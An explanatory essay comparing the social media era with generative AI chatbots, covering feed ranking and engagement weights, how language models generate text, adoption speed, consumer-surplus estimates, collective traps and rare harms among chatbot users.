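# What the Social Media Era Teaches About Deploying Generative AI

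## What is being compared, and how alike are the two?

A social media platform, such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or X (formerly Twitter), is a service where users post material and software decides which posts each user sees. A generative AI system is software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and produces text, images, audio or video on request. Most people know generative AI through conversational systems called chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A companion chatbot is one that serves as a friend, partner or confidant.

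Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, and ChatGPT in November 2022. In both cases companies released the product before legislators started on the rules. Since 2023 politicians, researchers and former platform employees have argued that the social media years hold lessons for AI. How far they are right depends on how alike the two technologies are, which is easiest to judge from what each does when someone opens the app.

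### From a post to a feed

A feed is the stream of posts that a user scrolls through. Suppose someone uploads a photograph. The platform stores it, runs automated checks for banned material, and from then on treats it as a candidate for other people's feeds. Each time one of those people opens the app, the recommender system (the software that chooses and orders the posts) gathers a pool of candidates, some from accounts the person follows and some from strangers. For every candidate it estimates how likely this particular person is to click, comment, share or linger, judging by what the person and similar people did before. In a typical design it then multiplies each estimate by a weight that the company has chosen and adds up the results:

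score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

The post with the highest score goes to the top, so the order depends heavily on the weights the company chooses. For example, post A might have a 10% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a comment, while post B has a 6% chance of a click and a 3% chance of a comment. If clicks and comments count equally, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.09, so A comes first. If the company decides that a comment is worth ten clicks, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.36, so B comes first, without anyone at the company having looked at either post.

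Engagement means measured user activity. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) lists the usual measures as time on the platform, clicks, shares, comments, return visits and session length. It points out that these leave out users' long-term health, the quality of public debate, the vulnerability of adolescents, and the welfare of people who never use the service. On this account, a feed that fills with angry posts is working as designed, because anger raises engagement and the software was built to find whatever does. According to *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), early recommender systems were designed to maximize clicks, views and likes, while later ones often aim to keep users over months, on the assumption that people who come back are satisfied. That assumption is shaky, since people also come back to things they would like to give up.

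### From a request to an answer

A chatbot generates text instead of choosing from a pool of posts. Its core is a language model, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. The developer trains it on an enormous quantity of text, a good deal of it from social media, adjusting the numbers until the model predicts well how a passage continues. *To Move Forward with AI* (Carlton and Neikrie, 2023) describes the software in use as repeatedly answering one question: "given the input so far, what should the next output be?"

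In more detail, the software cuts the user's request into short pieces of text called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" gets nearly all of the probability; after "My favourite colour is", several tokens share it. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the whole calculation again on the longer text, until it reaches a token that marks the end. The probability of a complete answer is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

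P(answer | request) = P(token₁ | request) × P(token₂ | request, token₁) × …

A model that has only learned to continue text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. People rate or correct sample answers, or the developer writes principles and trains the model to follow them. Image and video generators work differently, but they also build new output from learned patterns.

The important difference is that generative AI can produce a false answer that did not exist before the user asked, while a recommender system can only spread a falsehood that somebody has already posted. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record of a May 2023 hearing, contains a small example. Senator Amy Klobuchar's staff had asked ChatGPT to draft a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and to say where voters should go. The draft gave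 the address as 1234 Elm Street, which ChatGPT had made up.

### Global, public and semi-automated

Social media and generative AI services are both global, in that a company runs one service for people in most countries. Carozza and Nossel (2025), in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, note that OpenAI offers its products in over 150 countries. Both sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set up to review its decisions about users' posts. They argue that chatbot companies now share the platforms' awkward task of writing rules that are consistent across borders and still make sense locally.

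Social media and chatbots are both public in the sense that almost anyone can sign up, but what a chatbot produces is private. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026) explains that a researcher can study a feed from outside, at least for public profiles, by collecting what it displays. Only the user and the company can see a chat. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's team for machine learning ethics, concludes that outside audits of chatbots are extremely difficult and slow, because researchers may have to ask users to donate their conversations.

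A semi-automated system is a service whose output comes from people and software together, with no person reviewing most of it. Social media feeds and chatbots both fit this definition. In a feed, people write the posts and software selects which ones to show, whereas a chatbot's software writes the text in response to a user's request. The chatbot also relies on training text and ratings that strangers to the user supplied earlier.

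Neither social media companies nor AI developers could have employees read everything in advance, so both rely on content moderation, the rules and actions by which a company removes, limits or refuses material. Their written rules differ greatly in length. Carozza and Nossel counted roughly 80 pages in Meta's standards for posts at the end of 2025, and just over three in its published policy for its chatbot, Meta AI. Page counts are weak evidence of how well the rules work, and a developer can build limits into a model's training without publishing them. But the difference does suggest that companies began moderating chatbots more recently than posts.

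### How the comparison took hold

The comparison is almost as old as ChatGPT. Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) made an early version of it that March in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, published in the *New York Times*. In May it reached the US Senate, where Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing with a recording of voice-cloning software, trained on his speeches, reading remarks written by ChatGPT. "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media," he then said, and listed what he saw as the results, including online predators, toxic content and the exploitation of children. Senator Richard Durbin traced the failure to a decision to give a young industry breathing space, above all through Section 230, the 1996 US law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. At another hearing that July, Blumenthal said the mistake with social media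 had been "to delay and disregard the danger" (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*).

At the May hearing, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, granted that the comparison was tempting but told Klobuchar that "this is not social media". He called ChatGPT a "single-player experience", in which one person uses it to make something, can check or change the result, and has to go elsewhere to spread it. He also told the senators that OpenAI had no advertising business and so no wish to maximise use, and that it was so short of computer chips that it would prefer people to use ChatGPT less. Asked whether OpenAI would ever run ads, he answered "I wouldn't say never". The single-player point is a serious one about how the product works, but the advertising point is about how OpenAI chose to earn its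 money in 2023, which a company can change without changing the technology.

A fuller argument came in March 2024. Sanders and Schneier (2024), in *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*, named five attributes of social media that had harmed society, and held that AI has all of them:

1. Advertising. Early web users would not pay, so platforms sold ads, and ads gave them a reason to put engagement first. AI companies would come under pressure to place ads inside conversations, where a user can hardly tell a good recommendation from a paid one.
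2. Surveillance. Better-aimed ads fetch more money, so platforms collected ever more data about each person. A personal AI assistant is useful only if it holds more still.
3. Virality. A single post can reach hundreds of millions of people within minutes, and hostility towards political opponents travels best. AI makes such posts cheap to produce.
4. Lock-in, the cost of leaving a service, for example in lost contacts, stored data or personalisation.
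5. Monopolisation. A few firms come to dominate, and then treat their users worse because those users have nowhere to go.

Sanders, a data scientist, and Schneier, a security technologist, do not call these attributes evil in themselves, and several entries were forecasts in 2024. The forecast about ads has come true. Two other entries, virality and monopolisation, fit AI less well than the list suggests. The essay's own examples of virality take place on social media, such as a network of more than 1,100 Twitter accounts that seemed to run on ChatGPT. Monopolisation is likely enough in AI, but probably for a different reason. Facebook grew dominant partly through network effects, meaning that each new member made the service more useful to the others. A chatbot's usefulness depends little on whether a user's friends also use it. The cost of building the models keeps the number of leading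 AI developers small, as Carlton and Neikrie noted in 2023, and rules that weaken a social network's dominance would do little to change that.

The sequel, *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025), moves from attributes to decisions and describes four. Courts and agencies must decide whether existing law binds people who act through AI. Congress must decide on privacy, and states must decide whether to tax AI companies for the costs they impose on the public. Everyone else chooses which products to use. Sanders and Schneier argue that society had all four choices almost twenty years ago and got them wrong.

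Others had also turned their attention to government. *On moving fast and breaking things.. again* (Napoli and Adi, 2025) identifies missteps in how societies governed social media, including prizing innovation above other aims, relying on companies to regulate themselves, and lacking a dedicated regulator. In August 2025, 44 US attorneys general wrote to AI companies that social media had harmed children partly because government watchdogs were too slow, and added, "Lesson learned" (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). In Tech Policy Press' *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn From the Techlash*, a former member of TikTok's safety staff thought there would be less time to correct course with AI than there had been with social media platforms.

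Lessons about government depend less on how similar social media and generative AI are than lessons about design do, because a legislature can be slow to regulate any technology. But the delay matters only if the technology does harm that an early law would have prevented, so the similarity between the two is still relevant.

### Twenty-one features

Most of these writers pick out the similarities that suit their argument. Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, compared the two technologies more systematically, using a table of 21 features, and found them alike on 12 and different on nine. In *Position*, a revised version that appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Appel (2025) described the features as affordances, roughly the things that a technology allows people to do. The revision added four recommendations: counter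 political bias and the perception of it, address specific concerns such as young people's wellbeing and elections, support social science research that uses large data sets, and look beyond a few countries. Ruth Appel was a researcher at Stanford when the first version appeared and has since joined Anthropic, one of the companies the comparison concerns.

Social media and generative AI are similar in twelve rows and different in nine. These counts are a poor measure of overall similarity because they give every row the same weight, and some rows matter far more than others for a given harm. Five of the differences deserve a closer look.

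Social media software connects people with each other, while a chatbot is itself the conversation partner. If a teenager reads a cruel remark on Instagram, another person wrote it and the platform delivered it, but no other person is involved when a chatbot produces the remark. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman, called this the "fundamental distinction between reproducing content and generating content". The distinction affects who is responsible for the harm. It also affects trust, since a reader may trust a stranger's opinion less than that of a machine that has just helped with a tax form.

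A chatbot usually serves one user at a time, with no audience, like counts or crowd to join in. Harms that need spectators, such as public humiliation, have no obvious way to occur in a private chat. Privacy also removes a safeguard, because no bystander can see a bad exchange and report it.

A chatbot produces nothing until someone types a request, whereas a social media feed serves the next video whether or not the viewer wanted another. This gives chatbot users more control over what they see, though less than it appears, because the system determines what else goes into the answer.

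Chatbots also have a wider range of uses than social media platforms. People go to a platform mainly to see and post things, but they ask the same chatbot to correct an essay, explain a blood test, write software and talk over a divorce. A rule that suits one of these uses may be absurd for another, which makes a chatbot harder to regulate as a single product than a feed is.

The last difference is when moderation happens. Platforms screen some uploads, but many posts go live first and come down later, after a complaint or an automated check. A chatbot company moderates before the user sees anything, by training the model to refuse certain requests and sometimes by filtering answers before displaying them. At the 2023 hearing, Altman gave violent content, encouragement of self-harm and adult material as examples of what GPT-4, OpenAI's model at the time, would refuse. In principle this is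 the stronger position, since the company can stop harm in advance, but it also makes a failure harder to blame on anyone else. As Carozza and Nossel put it, moderation on platforms deals mainly with what users may post, while disputes over chatbots concern what the company's own system tells the user.

Appel compiled the table in 2024, and the products have moved since.

| Appel's contrast in 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
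|---|---|
| The chatbot is the conversation partner | Holds |
| It serves one user at a time | Mostly holds. Users can share chats by link, and OpenAI introduced group chats in November 2025 |
| It acts on request | Weaker. ChatGPT Pulse, launched in September 2025, prepares a daily briefing without a fresh request, and AI agents can work for hours on one instruction |
| It serves many purposes | Holds, and the range has widened |
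| Moderation comes before the user sees anything | Holds for private chats. Material that users go on to publish needs moderating again |
| Subscriptions pay for it | Out of date. OpenAI shows ads to some ChatGPT users, as Belli reports |

The clearest exception is a product that combines the two technologies. In September 2025 Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, and OpenAI launched Sora, a similar app. Generative AI makes the videos in these feeds and a recommender system determines who sees them, so nearly every mechanism of social media is present from launch.

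Appel's contrast between predictive and generative AI has blurred as well. The software behind a feed predicts what a person will do with existing material, while generative AI makes new material. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, argue that policymakers designed many of their tools for predictive systems, and that some of the assumptions behind those tools fail for generative ones. The two techniques are still distinct, but the line between companies or apps that use one and those that use the other is fading. In 2023, Snapchat put a chatbot at the top of some users' friends lists. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2026) examines what can go wrong when developers build generative models into recommender systems. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) surveys how the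 40 most popular platforms treat AI-generated posts. It therefore makes more sense to ask which mechanisms a product uses than whether it counts as "social media" or "AI".

### When does a lesson carry over?

A lesson from social media applies to generative AI only if the mechanism that produced the outcome on social media is also at work in generative AI. Checking this means identifying the outcome, tracing what caused it, and seeing whether each cause is present in the AI product. Two technologies can share many features and still differ in the one that caused the harm, so a general resemblance is not enough. If a lesson does not carry over, generative AI may still cause the same harm in another way, or cause a new harm, but the evidence for that has to come from generative AI itself.

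The comparison holds only partly for lock-in. People stayed with social media services they had come to dislike for two reasons. Someone who left Facebook lost touch with friends there, and persuading all of them to move at once was nearly impossible. Users had also built up photographs, posts and connections over years and could not easily take them along. A chatbot user who switches to a rival loses no friends, so the first reason doesn't apply. The second does, because the system has stored information about the person's work, tastes, health and family. Sanders and Schneier compare this personal context to the time people put into building a following on a social network, and propose that regulators require companies to let users move this context from one AI service to another.

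By this test, a rule on data portability carries over to chatbots, but a rule that makes rival networks exchange messages, so that friends can stay in touch across services, addresses a problem that chatbots mostly do not have. Sanders and Schneier argue for the effect but do not measure it, so its strength remains open. A determined user can copy a page of preferences from one chatbot to another by hand, whereas nobody could move three hundred friends between social networks that way. For some people, the bond they form with a companion chatbot may do more to keep them using it than any data it stores.

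One lesson that fails to carry over to generative AI concerns how hostile material takes over a network. *Scientists Created an Entire Social Network Where Every User Is a Bot* (Tangermann, 2025) reports an experiment by Petter Törnberg and Maik Larooij of the University of Amsterdam. They simulated a platform whose users were all chatbots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o model and tried six remedies, including a chronological feed, more prominence for diverse viewpoints, and hidden follower counts. None worked well. The chronological feed spread attention more evenly but pushed extreme content to the top. Törnberg attributes the problem to a loop in which toxic posts affect who connects with whom, and those connections then determine what everybody sees next. He concedes that simulated users have their own biases and limitations, so the result gives reason to doubt simple changes to the feed but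 doesn't prove that real platforms can't be fixed.

Every link in that loop needs users who can see and follow one another, and an ordinary chat has no such users. What ChatGPT tells one person does not change whom another person follows or what they see on their screen, so a finding about polarised networks is no reason to expect private chats to polarise people in the same way. Chats might polarise people differently, by persuasion for instance, but that would need its own evidence. The experiment also shows how much the connections matter, because its users were copies of the same model that answers one person at a time in ChatGPT. They formed a polarised network once the researchers let them post to and follow each other. An AI product that includes such connections, as a shared video feed does, has the same mechanism, so the lesson applies to it.

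## How fast did each spread, and what do people gain from them?

Facebook started in February 2004 as a site for Harvard students. According to company figures in an Associated Press timeline (2012), it had 1 million users at the end of 2004, 12 million at the end of 2006, 100 million in August 2008 and 500 million in July 2010. It passed a billion monthly users on 14 September 2012 (Price, *Social Media*, 2012), about eight and a half years after the Harvard launch and six years after it opened to the general public.

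ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in less than four years. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022 and counted 100 million weekly users within a year, more than 700 million by the end of July 2025 and more than 900 million in February 2026. On 31 July 2026 the company announced a billion active users across all its products, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). ChatGPT alone passed a billion weekly users in August. In December 2026 it had about 1.2 billion, and OpenAI had more than 100 million paying subscribers, as Faisal reported in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026).

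The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* lines up several services by age, using mostly the companies' own counts:

| Service | Launch | Months to a billion users | Users counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | February 2004 (Harvard only) | 103 | Monthly |
| Instagram | October 2010 | 92 | Monthly |
| TikTok, outside China | September 2017 | 49 | Monthly |
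| ChatGPT | November 2022 | 44 | Weekly |
| Gemini | March 2023 (as Bard) | 41 | Monthly |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | 20 | Monthly |

A weekly count is stricter than a monthly one, so the table slightly understates ChatGPT's lead over the social platforms. But 1.2 billion weekly users may be fewer than 1.2 billion people. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) cites a footnote in OpenAI's research, according to which the company counted signed-in users by login and everyone else by browser cookie. Someone who uses ChatGPT on a phone and a laptop without signing in could count twice. Sensor Tower, which estimates app use independently, put ChatGPT at about 1.1 billion monthly users in May 2026, so the rough size of the audience is not in much doubt.

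### Why chatbots could spread faster

Much of ChatGPT's speed probably came from when it launched. Facebook's first members needed a computer and a college email address, and the iPhone did not go on sale until 2007. By 2022 billions of people carried a smartphone and could sign up for a new service with an account they already had. TikTok, which launched five years before ChatGPT, took only five months longer to reach a billion users, and for about two and a half years it had more users than ChatGPT did at the same age. Meta and Google also put Meta AI and Gemini inside apps and phones that people were already using, so the totals for those two are a weaker measure of how many people went looking for a chatbot.

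The other reason is that a chatbot is useful even if nobody else uses it, so the first person in a town to open ChatGPT got the same service as everyone else. Network effects slow a social network's growth at the start and speed it up later. Facebook's growth fits that pattern, since it took four and a half years to reach its first 100 million users and less than two more to add the next 400 million. TikTok largely avoided the slow start too, because its feed shows videos from strangers.

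Facebook had 50 million users in October 2007. ChatGPT had a billion at the same age, so a fault in its design could reach 20 times as many people. Across the 72 countries in *Estimating the association between Facebook adoption and well-being in 72 countries*, Facebook's daily users amounted to 4% of people aged 13 to 34 in 2008 and 70% in 2019. In a St. Louis Fed survey that the Richmond Fed cites, 55% of people in the United States said they used AI by August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. That figure includes occasional users, so it is not directly comparable with daily Facebook use. Still, researchers and legislators had several years when Facebook was popular but not yet everywhere, and they had far less time with chatbots.

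### What people use them for

People use social media largely for entertainment, and less than they used to for keeping up with friends. In a November 2025 ruling that rejected the US government's monopoly case against Meta, Judge James Boasberg said users spend 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram viewing friends' posts.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on chatbots. The team, most of them at OpenAI, used software to sort a large sample of messages by topic so that nobody had to read private chats. Practical guidance (tutoring, how-to advice, fitness plans), seeking information, and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Computer programming and self-expression were each a small share, and messages about relationships and personal reflection came to only 1.9%. Messages unrelated to work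 grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total in about a year. The number of ChatGPT users grew faster in lower-income countries, where the quality of answers in local languages varies widely.

OpenAI also sorted the messages by purpose. According to its summary of the same research, *How people are using ChatGPT*, users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages and asked the chatbot to do something, such as draft a letter, in 40%. The other 11% were mostly reflection and play.

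The company has since extended the series to September 2026 in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which draws on a million messages a month from adults. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through the files:

| Share of ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
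| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Anything related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |

The audience has also broadened. People with typically feminine first names sent 42.2% of messages at the start of the period and 51.8% at the end, and the share from users aged 18 to 24 fell from 39.3% to 30.6%.

These figures leave out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, so the drop in programming may be partly due to programmers moving elsewhere. The new work share also can't be compared with the 2025 paper's because OpenAI enlarged the sample and recalculated the earlier months, as Rijo explains in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026).

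Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study from outside OpenAI, found somewhat more personal use. Tens of thousands of people in the United States agreed to share a year of their ChatGPT conversations, 3.4 million in all. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of them, more than any other of the 28 subjects. Some health content, including emotional support, appeared in 22% of conversations, and a fifth of those were about emotional support. That is roughly 4% of all conversations, about twice the 1.9% in the OpenAI study. The two categories are not the same, and Rutgers counted whole conversations from volunteers in one country, so the two figures do not contradict each other. Both imply that although most people do not use ChatGPT as a confidant most of the time, a great many of its billion users sometimes do.

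Teenagers' answers look similar. *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 64% of US teens said they had used chatbots. The most common uses were finding information and getting help with schoolwork, while 47% had used them for fun and about 12% for emotional support or advice. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Huamani and Ortutay that for teens it is "much easier to point to the upsides" of AI than of social media. She doubts that time limits, often proposed for social media, would suit a tool that also does tutoring. Using a chatbot for schoolwork doesn't necessarily mean learning from it, though, since a pupil may have it write the essay.

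### Putting a price on a free service

Free services barely appear in economic statistics because gross domestic product (GDP) is based on what people pay. Economists therefore try to measure consumer surplus, the difference between the most a person would pay for something and its price. Few people can say what they would pay for something they have always had for free, so researchers instead ask how much money they would accept to go without it. This amount is called willingness to accept.

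*How much is social media worth?* used an auction with real money to get honest answers about how much people value Facebook. In the simplest version, participants each name the sum they would need to leave Facebook for a set time. The lowest bidder has to leave and receives the amount of the second-lowest bid. Exaggerating cannot raise the payment and can make the bidder miss a deal worth taking, so the best strategy is to name one's true price. On average, people wanted more than $1,000 to stay off Facebook for a year.

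Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being*, used a method that is easier to run on thousands of people. They offered each participant a single amount to give up Facebook for a month, varied the amount from person to person, and recorded who accepted. So that the answers had real consequences, they carried out the choice for about one participant in 200 and paid only those who stayed off Facebook. The median value, the amount at which half would accept, was about $48 a month in 2016 and $38 in 2017. Collis has calculated that adding the gains from Facebook alone to a welfare-adjusted version of GDP raises US growth by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year between 2004 and 2017.

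Collis and Brynjolfsson later applied the approach to generative AI. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), they put the surplus to Americans at $97 billion in 2024, against roughly $7 billion in US revenue for four leading companies. *What is Generative AI Worth?* has newer figures, from surveys in July 2025 and March 2026. The average payment that people wanted for a month without chatbots rose from $98 to $124.50, and the number of adult users from 98 million to 115 million. The total for 2026 follows directly:

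115 million users × $124.50 a month × 12 months ≈ $172 billion a year

The median was $11.40, up from $3.40, so half the people surveyed would give up every chatbot for a month for that much or less. Most of the $172 billion comes from a minority who would want hundreds of dollars. This makes the total uncertain, because researchers who make yes-or-no offers never observe the exact amount the keenest users would accept. They have to estimate it from a fitted curve, which affects the average but not the median.

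Taken at face value, the medians mean that a typical American valued Facebook in 2017 more than three times as much as a typical American valued chatbots in 2026. This does not mean that chatbots are less useful, because willingness to accept measures how much better a service is than the best alternative. Someone without a chatbot can still use a search engine, while someone without Facebook in 2017 could not easily find the same friends elsewhere. Willingness to accept also measures what people want, which can differ from what is good for them, as experiments in which people quit social media suggest.

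### The collective trap

All of these estimates assume that everyone else's behavior stays the same. For a social platform, that assumption can completely change the answer, as Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) showed in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They asked more than 1,000 US college students to put a price on their TikTok and Instagram accounts, with real money at stake. The average student wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks and $47 to give up Instagram while everyone else stayed, so both platforms are valuable by the usual method.

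The researchers then asked about a different offer, in which the other students at the university would leave too. The average user was now willing to pay $28 to have everyone off TikTok and $10 to have everyone off Instagram. They calculated that 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed. These users stayed because being the only one absent would be worse. Anyone who leaves misses the jokes, plans and gossip, and each person who stays gives the others more to miss. The researchers call this a collective trap, and no individual can escape it by making better choices.

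A student who stops using an ordinary chatbot such as ChatGPT does not miss invitations from friends. So if fear of missing out keeps people on TikTok, the finding gives no reason to think chatbot users are trapped too.

Such a trap can also form without friends being involved. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of luxury brands, which people may buy because going without looks bad once others have them. Competition could have the same effect with chatbots. Suppose a teacher grades essays against each other. If half the class uses a chatbot, a pupil who writes unaided gets a lower mark for the same work as before, and so has a reason to use one too. Once everyone does, the ranking may be the same as it was at the start, and the class may have learned less. Similarly, a polished job application letter stops being an advantage when every applicant has one, and employers have more letters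 to read. Each person would demand payment to give up the chatbot alone, but might still prefer that nobody had it.

This argument rests on incentives, and it fits some uses much better than others. Someone who asks what a rash might be, or how to fix a tap, gains nothing at another person's expense. Researchers could test the argument by repeating the experiment with chatbots, asking students how much they would want to be paid to give them up for a term, first alone and then together with their whole year group. The $172 billion estimate can't settle the question because respondents valued only their own loss of access. It overstates what society gains to the extent that chatbots help people get ahead of each other.

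### Rare harm among a billion users

Most users can benefit while a small share have serious trouble, and with an audience this large, a small share can be a very large number of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

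OpenAI was then reporting about 800 million weekly users. The first column of numbers below applies the percentages to that count. The second applies them to the latest count, but only as an illustration, since the rates may have changed.

| Warning sign | Share of weekly users | Of 800 million (October 2025) | Of 1.2 billion (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
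| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

Adding the rows would count users who show more than one sign more than once. Multiplying the weekly figures by 52 to get yearly ones could also count the same person many times.

The numbers describe what users wrote, not whether ChatGPT harmed them. Many people are in distress whether or not they own a phone. In the US government's 2023 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, about 5% of adults reported serious thoughts of suicide in the past year. Any service that a billion people confide in will receive messages from some people in distress. The table would count someone who came to ChatGPT in crisis and left with a helpline number the same way as someone who came mildly troubled and left worse.

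The detection is also imprecise. OpenAI compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. In a hypothetical group of a million users, 1,000 are at risk. Software that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would find 900 real cases and raise 999 false alarms, so more than half of the people it flagged would not be at risk. False alarms inflate the count and missed cases reduce it, but OpenAI has not published the error rates that would show how far off its estimates are.

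To get from warning signs to harm one needs another factor:

people harmed = users × share showing warning signs × share of those whom the chatbot made worse

OpenAI gave the second factor but not the third. It reported that an update had cut the rate of unsatisfactory answers by 65% to 80%, but it did not give the starting rate, and an unsatisfactory answer does not always hurt anyone. The result depends almost entirely on the missing third factor. If ChatGPT made things worse for one in 100 of the 1.2 million people whose chats showed signs of suicidal planning, it harmed 12,000 people that week. If it made things worse for one in 10,000, it harmed 120. The number of people it helped is just as uncertain and could be larger than either figure.

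## Are chatbots tuned to hold attention, as feeds were?

Whether a chatbot helps or harms someone in distress depends partly on what its developer trained it to do. Social media companies tuned their feeds for engagement, while chatbot developers mostly tune for the approval of people who rate the answers. Both measures record how a person reacts in the moment, which is a weakness even if approval sounds like a better target.

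### How Facebook came to reward angry comments

The order of posts in a feed depends on how much weight the company gives to each kind of action. In January 2018 Facebook announced a major change to what its feed favored. Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing*, described the aim as a feed "more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation". Facebook wanted more of what it called "meaningful social interactions".

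The company counted these interactions in points. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a *Wall Street Journal* article based on internal documents, report that a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Leaving out the multipliers and the rarer actions, the number of points a post could expect from one viewer was:

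expected points = 1 × P(like) + 5 × P(reaction) + 30 × P(comment)

Suppose the feed has to choose between a useful post that explains a new bus timetable and an angry one that blames a group of residents for the delays. The probabilities here are invented:

| Post | P(like) | P(reaction) | P(comment) | Score if every action counts 1 | Score with the 2018 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 20% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.225 | 0.45 |
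| Angry | 5% | 3% | 3% | 0.11 | 1.10 |

When a like counts for one point and a reaction for five, the angry post ranks first if a comment counts for more than four points, and Facebook counted each comment as 30.

The number came from experiments. According to a CNN story carried by the broadcaster KEYT, Facebook gave some posts slightly more likes and others slightly more comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts the people who received them would write. Comments got a high weight because they encouraged people to keep posting. The weight did not depend on whether a comment was friendly or whether readers were glad to have seen the post.

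Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice for users' wellbeing and predicted that people would spend less time on the site. Facebook also had a second motive, according to the internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. In tests in August 2018, people did spend less time on the site, but the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. People also found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances.

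But many users surveyed that summer thought their feeds had got worse, and Facebook's researchers found misinformation and violent material unusually common among reshared posts. Publishers and politicians adapted their posts to the change. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. Both had an interest in blaming Facebook (BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13%), but Facebook's own data scientists reached a similar view.

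Fixing the problem meant giving up some interactions. Staff proposed removing a boost for posts likely to be reshared in long chains. Facebook removed it for civic and health information in spring 2020, but according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg did not want to go further if doing so materially reduced meaningful social interactions. Facebook also gave extra weight to emoji reactions, counting each as five likes from 2017, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. It cut the angry emoji's weight to four likes in 2018. By 2019 its data scientists had found that posts with angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news, and the company eventually cut the weight to zero, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*.

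### What Twitter users engaged with and what they wanted

The Facebook documents can't show how much of the anger came from the ranking and how much from users' choices about whom to follow. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes an audit of Twitter designed to separate these two causes. Twitter's software at the time predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

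In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 US users, who installed a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had picked for each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, judging what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

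The algorithm's picks expressed more anger than tweets in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings usually vary). They also expressed more partisanship and more hostility to the other political side, each by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the gap in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. When users rated how much they wanted to see each tweet, the algorithm's picks scored only 0.06 higher overall, and its political picks scored 0.18 lower than the chronological feed's political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so extra time was poor evidence that people were getting the political posts they wanted.

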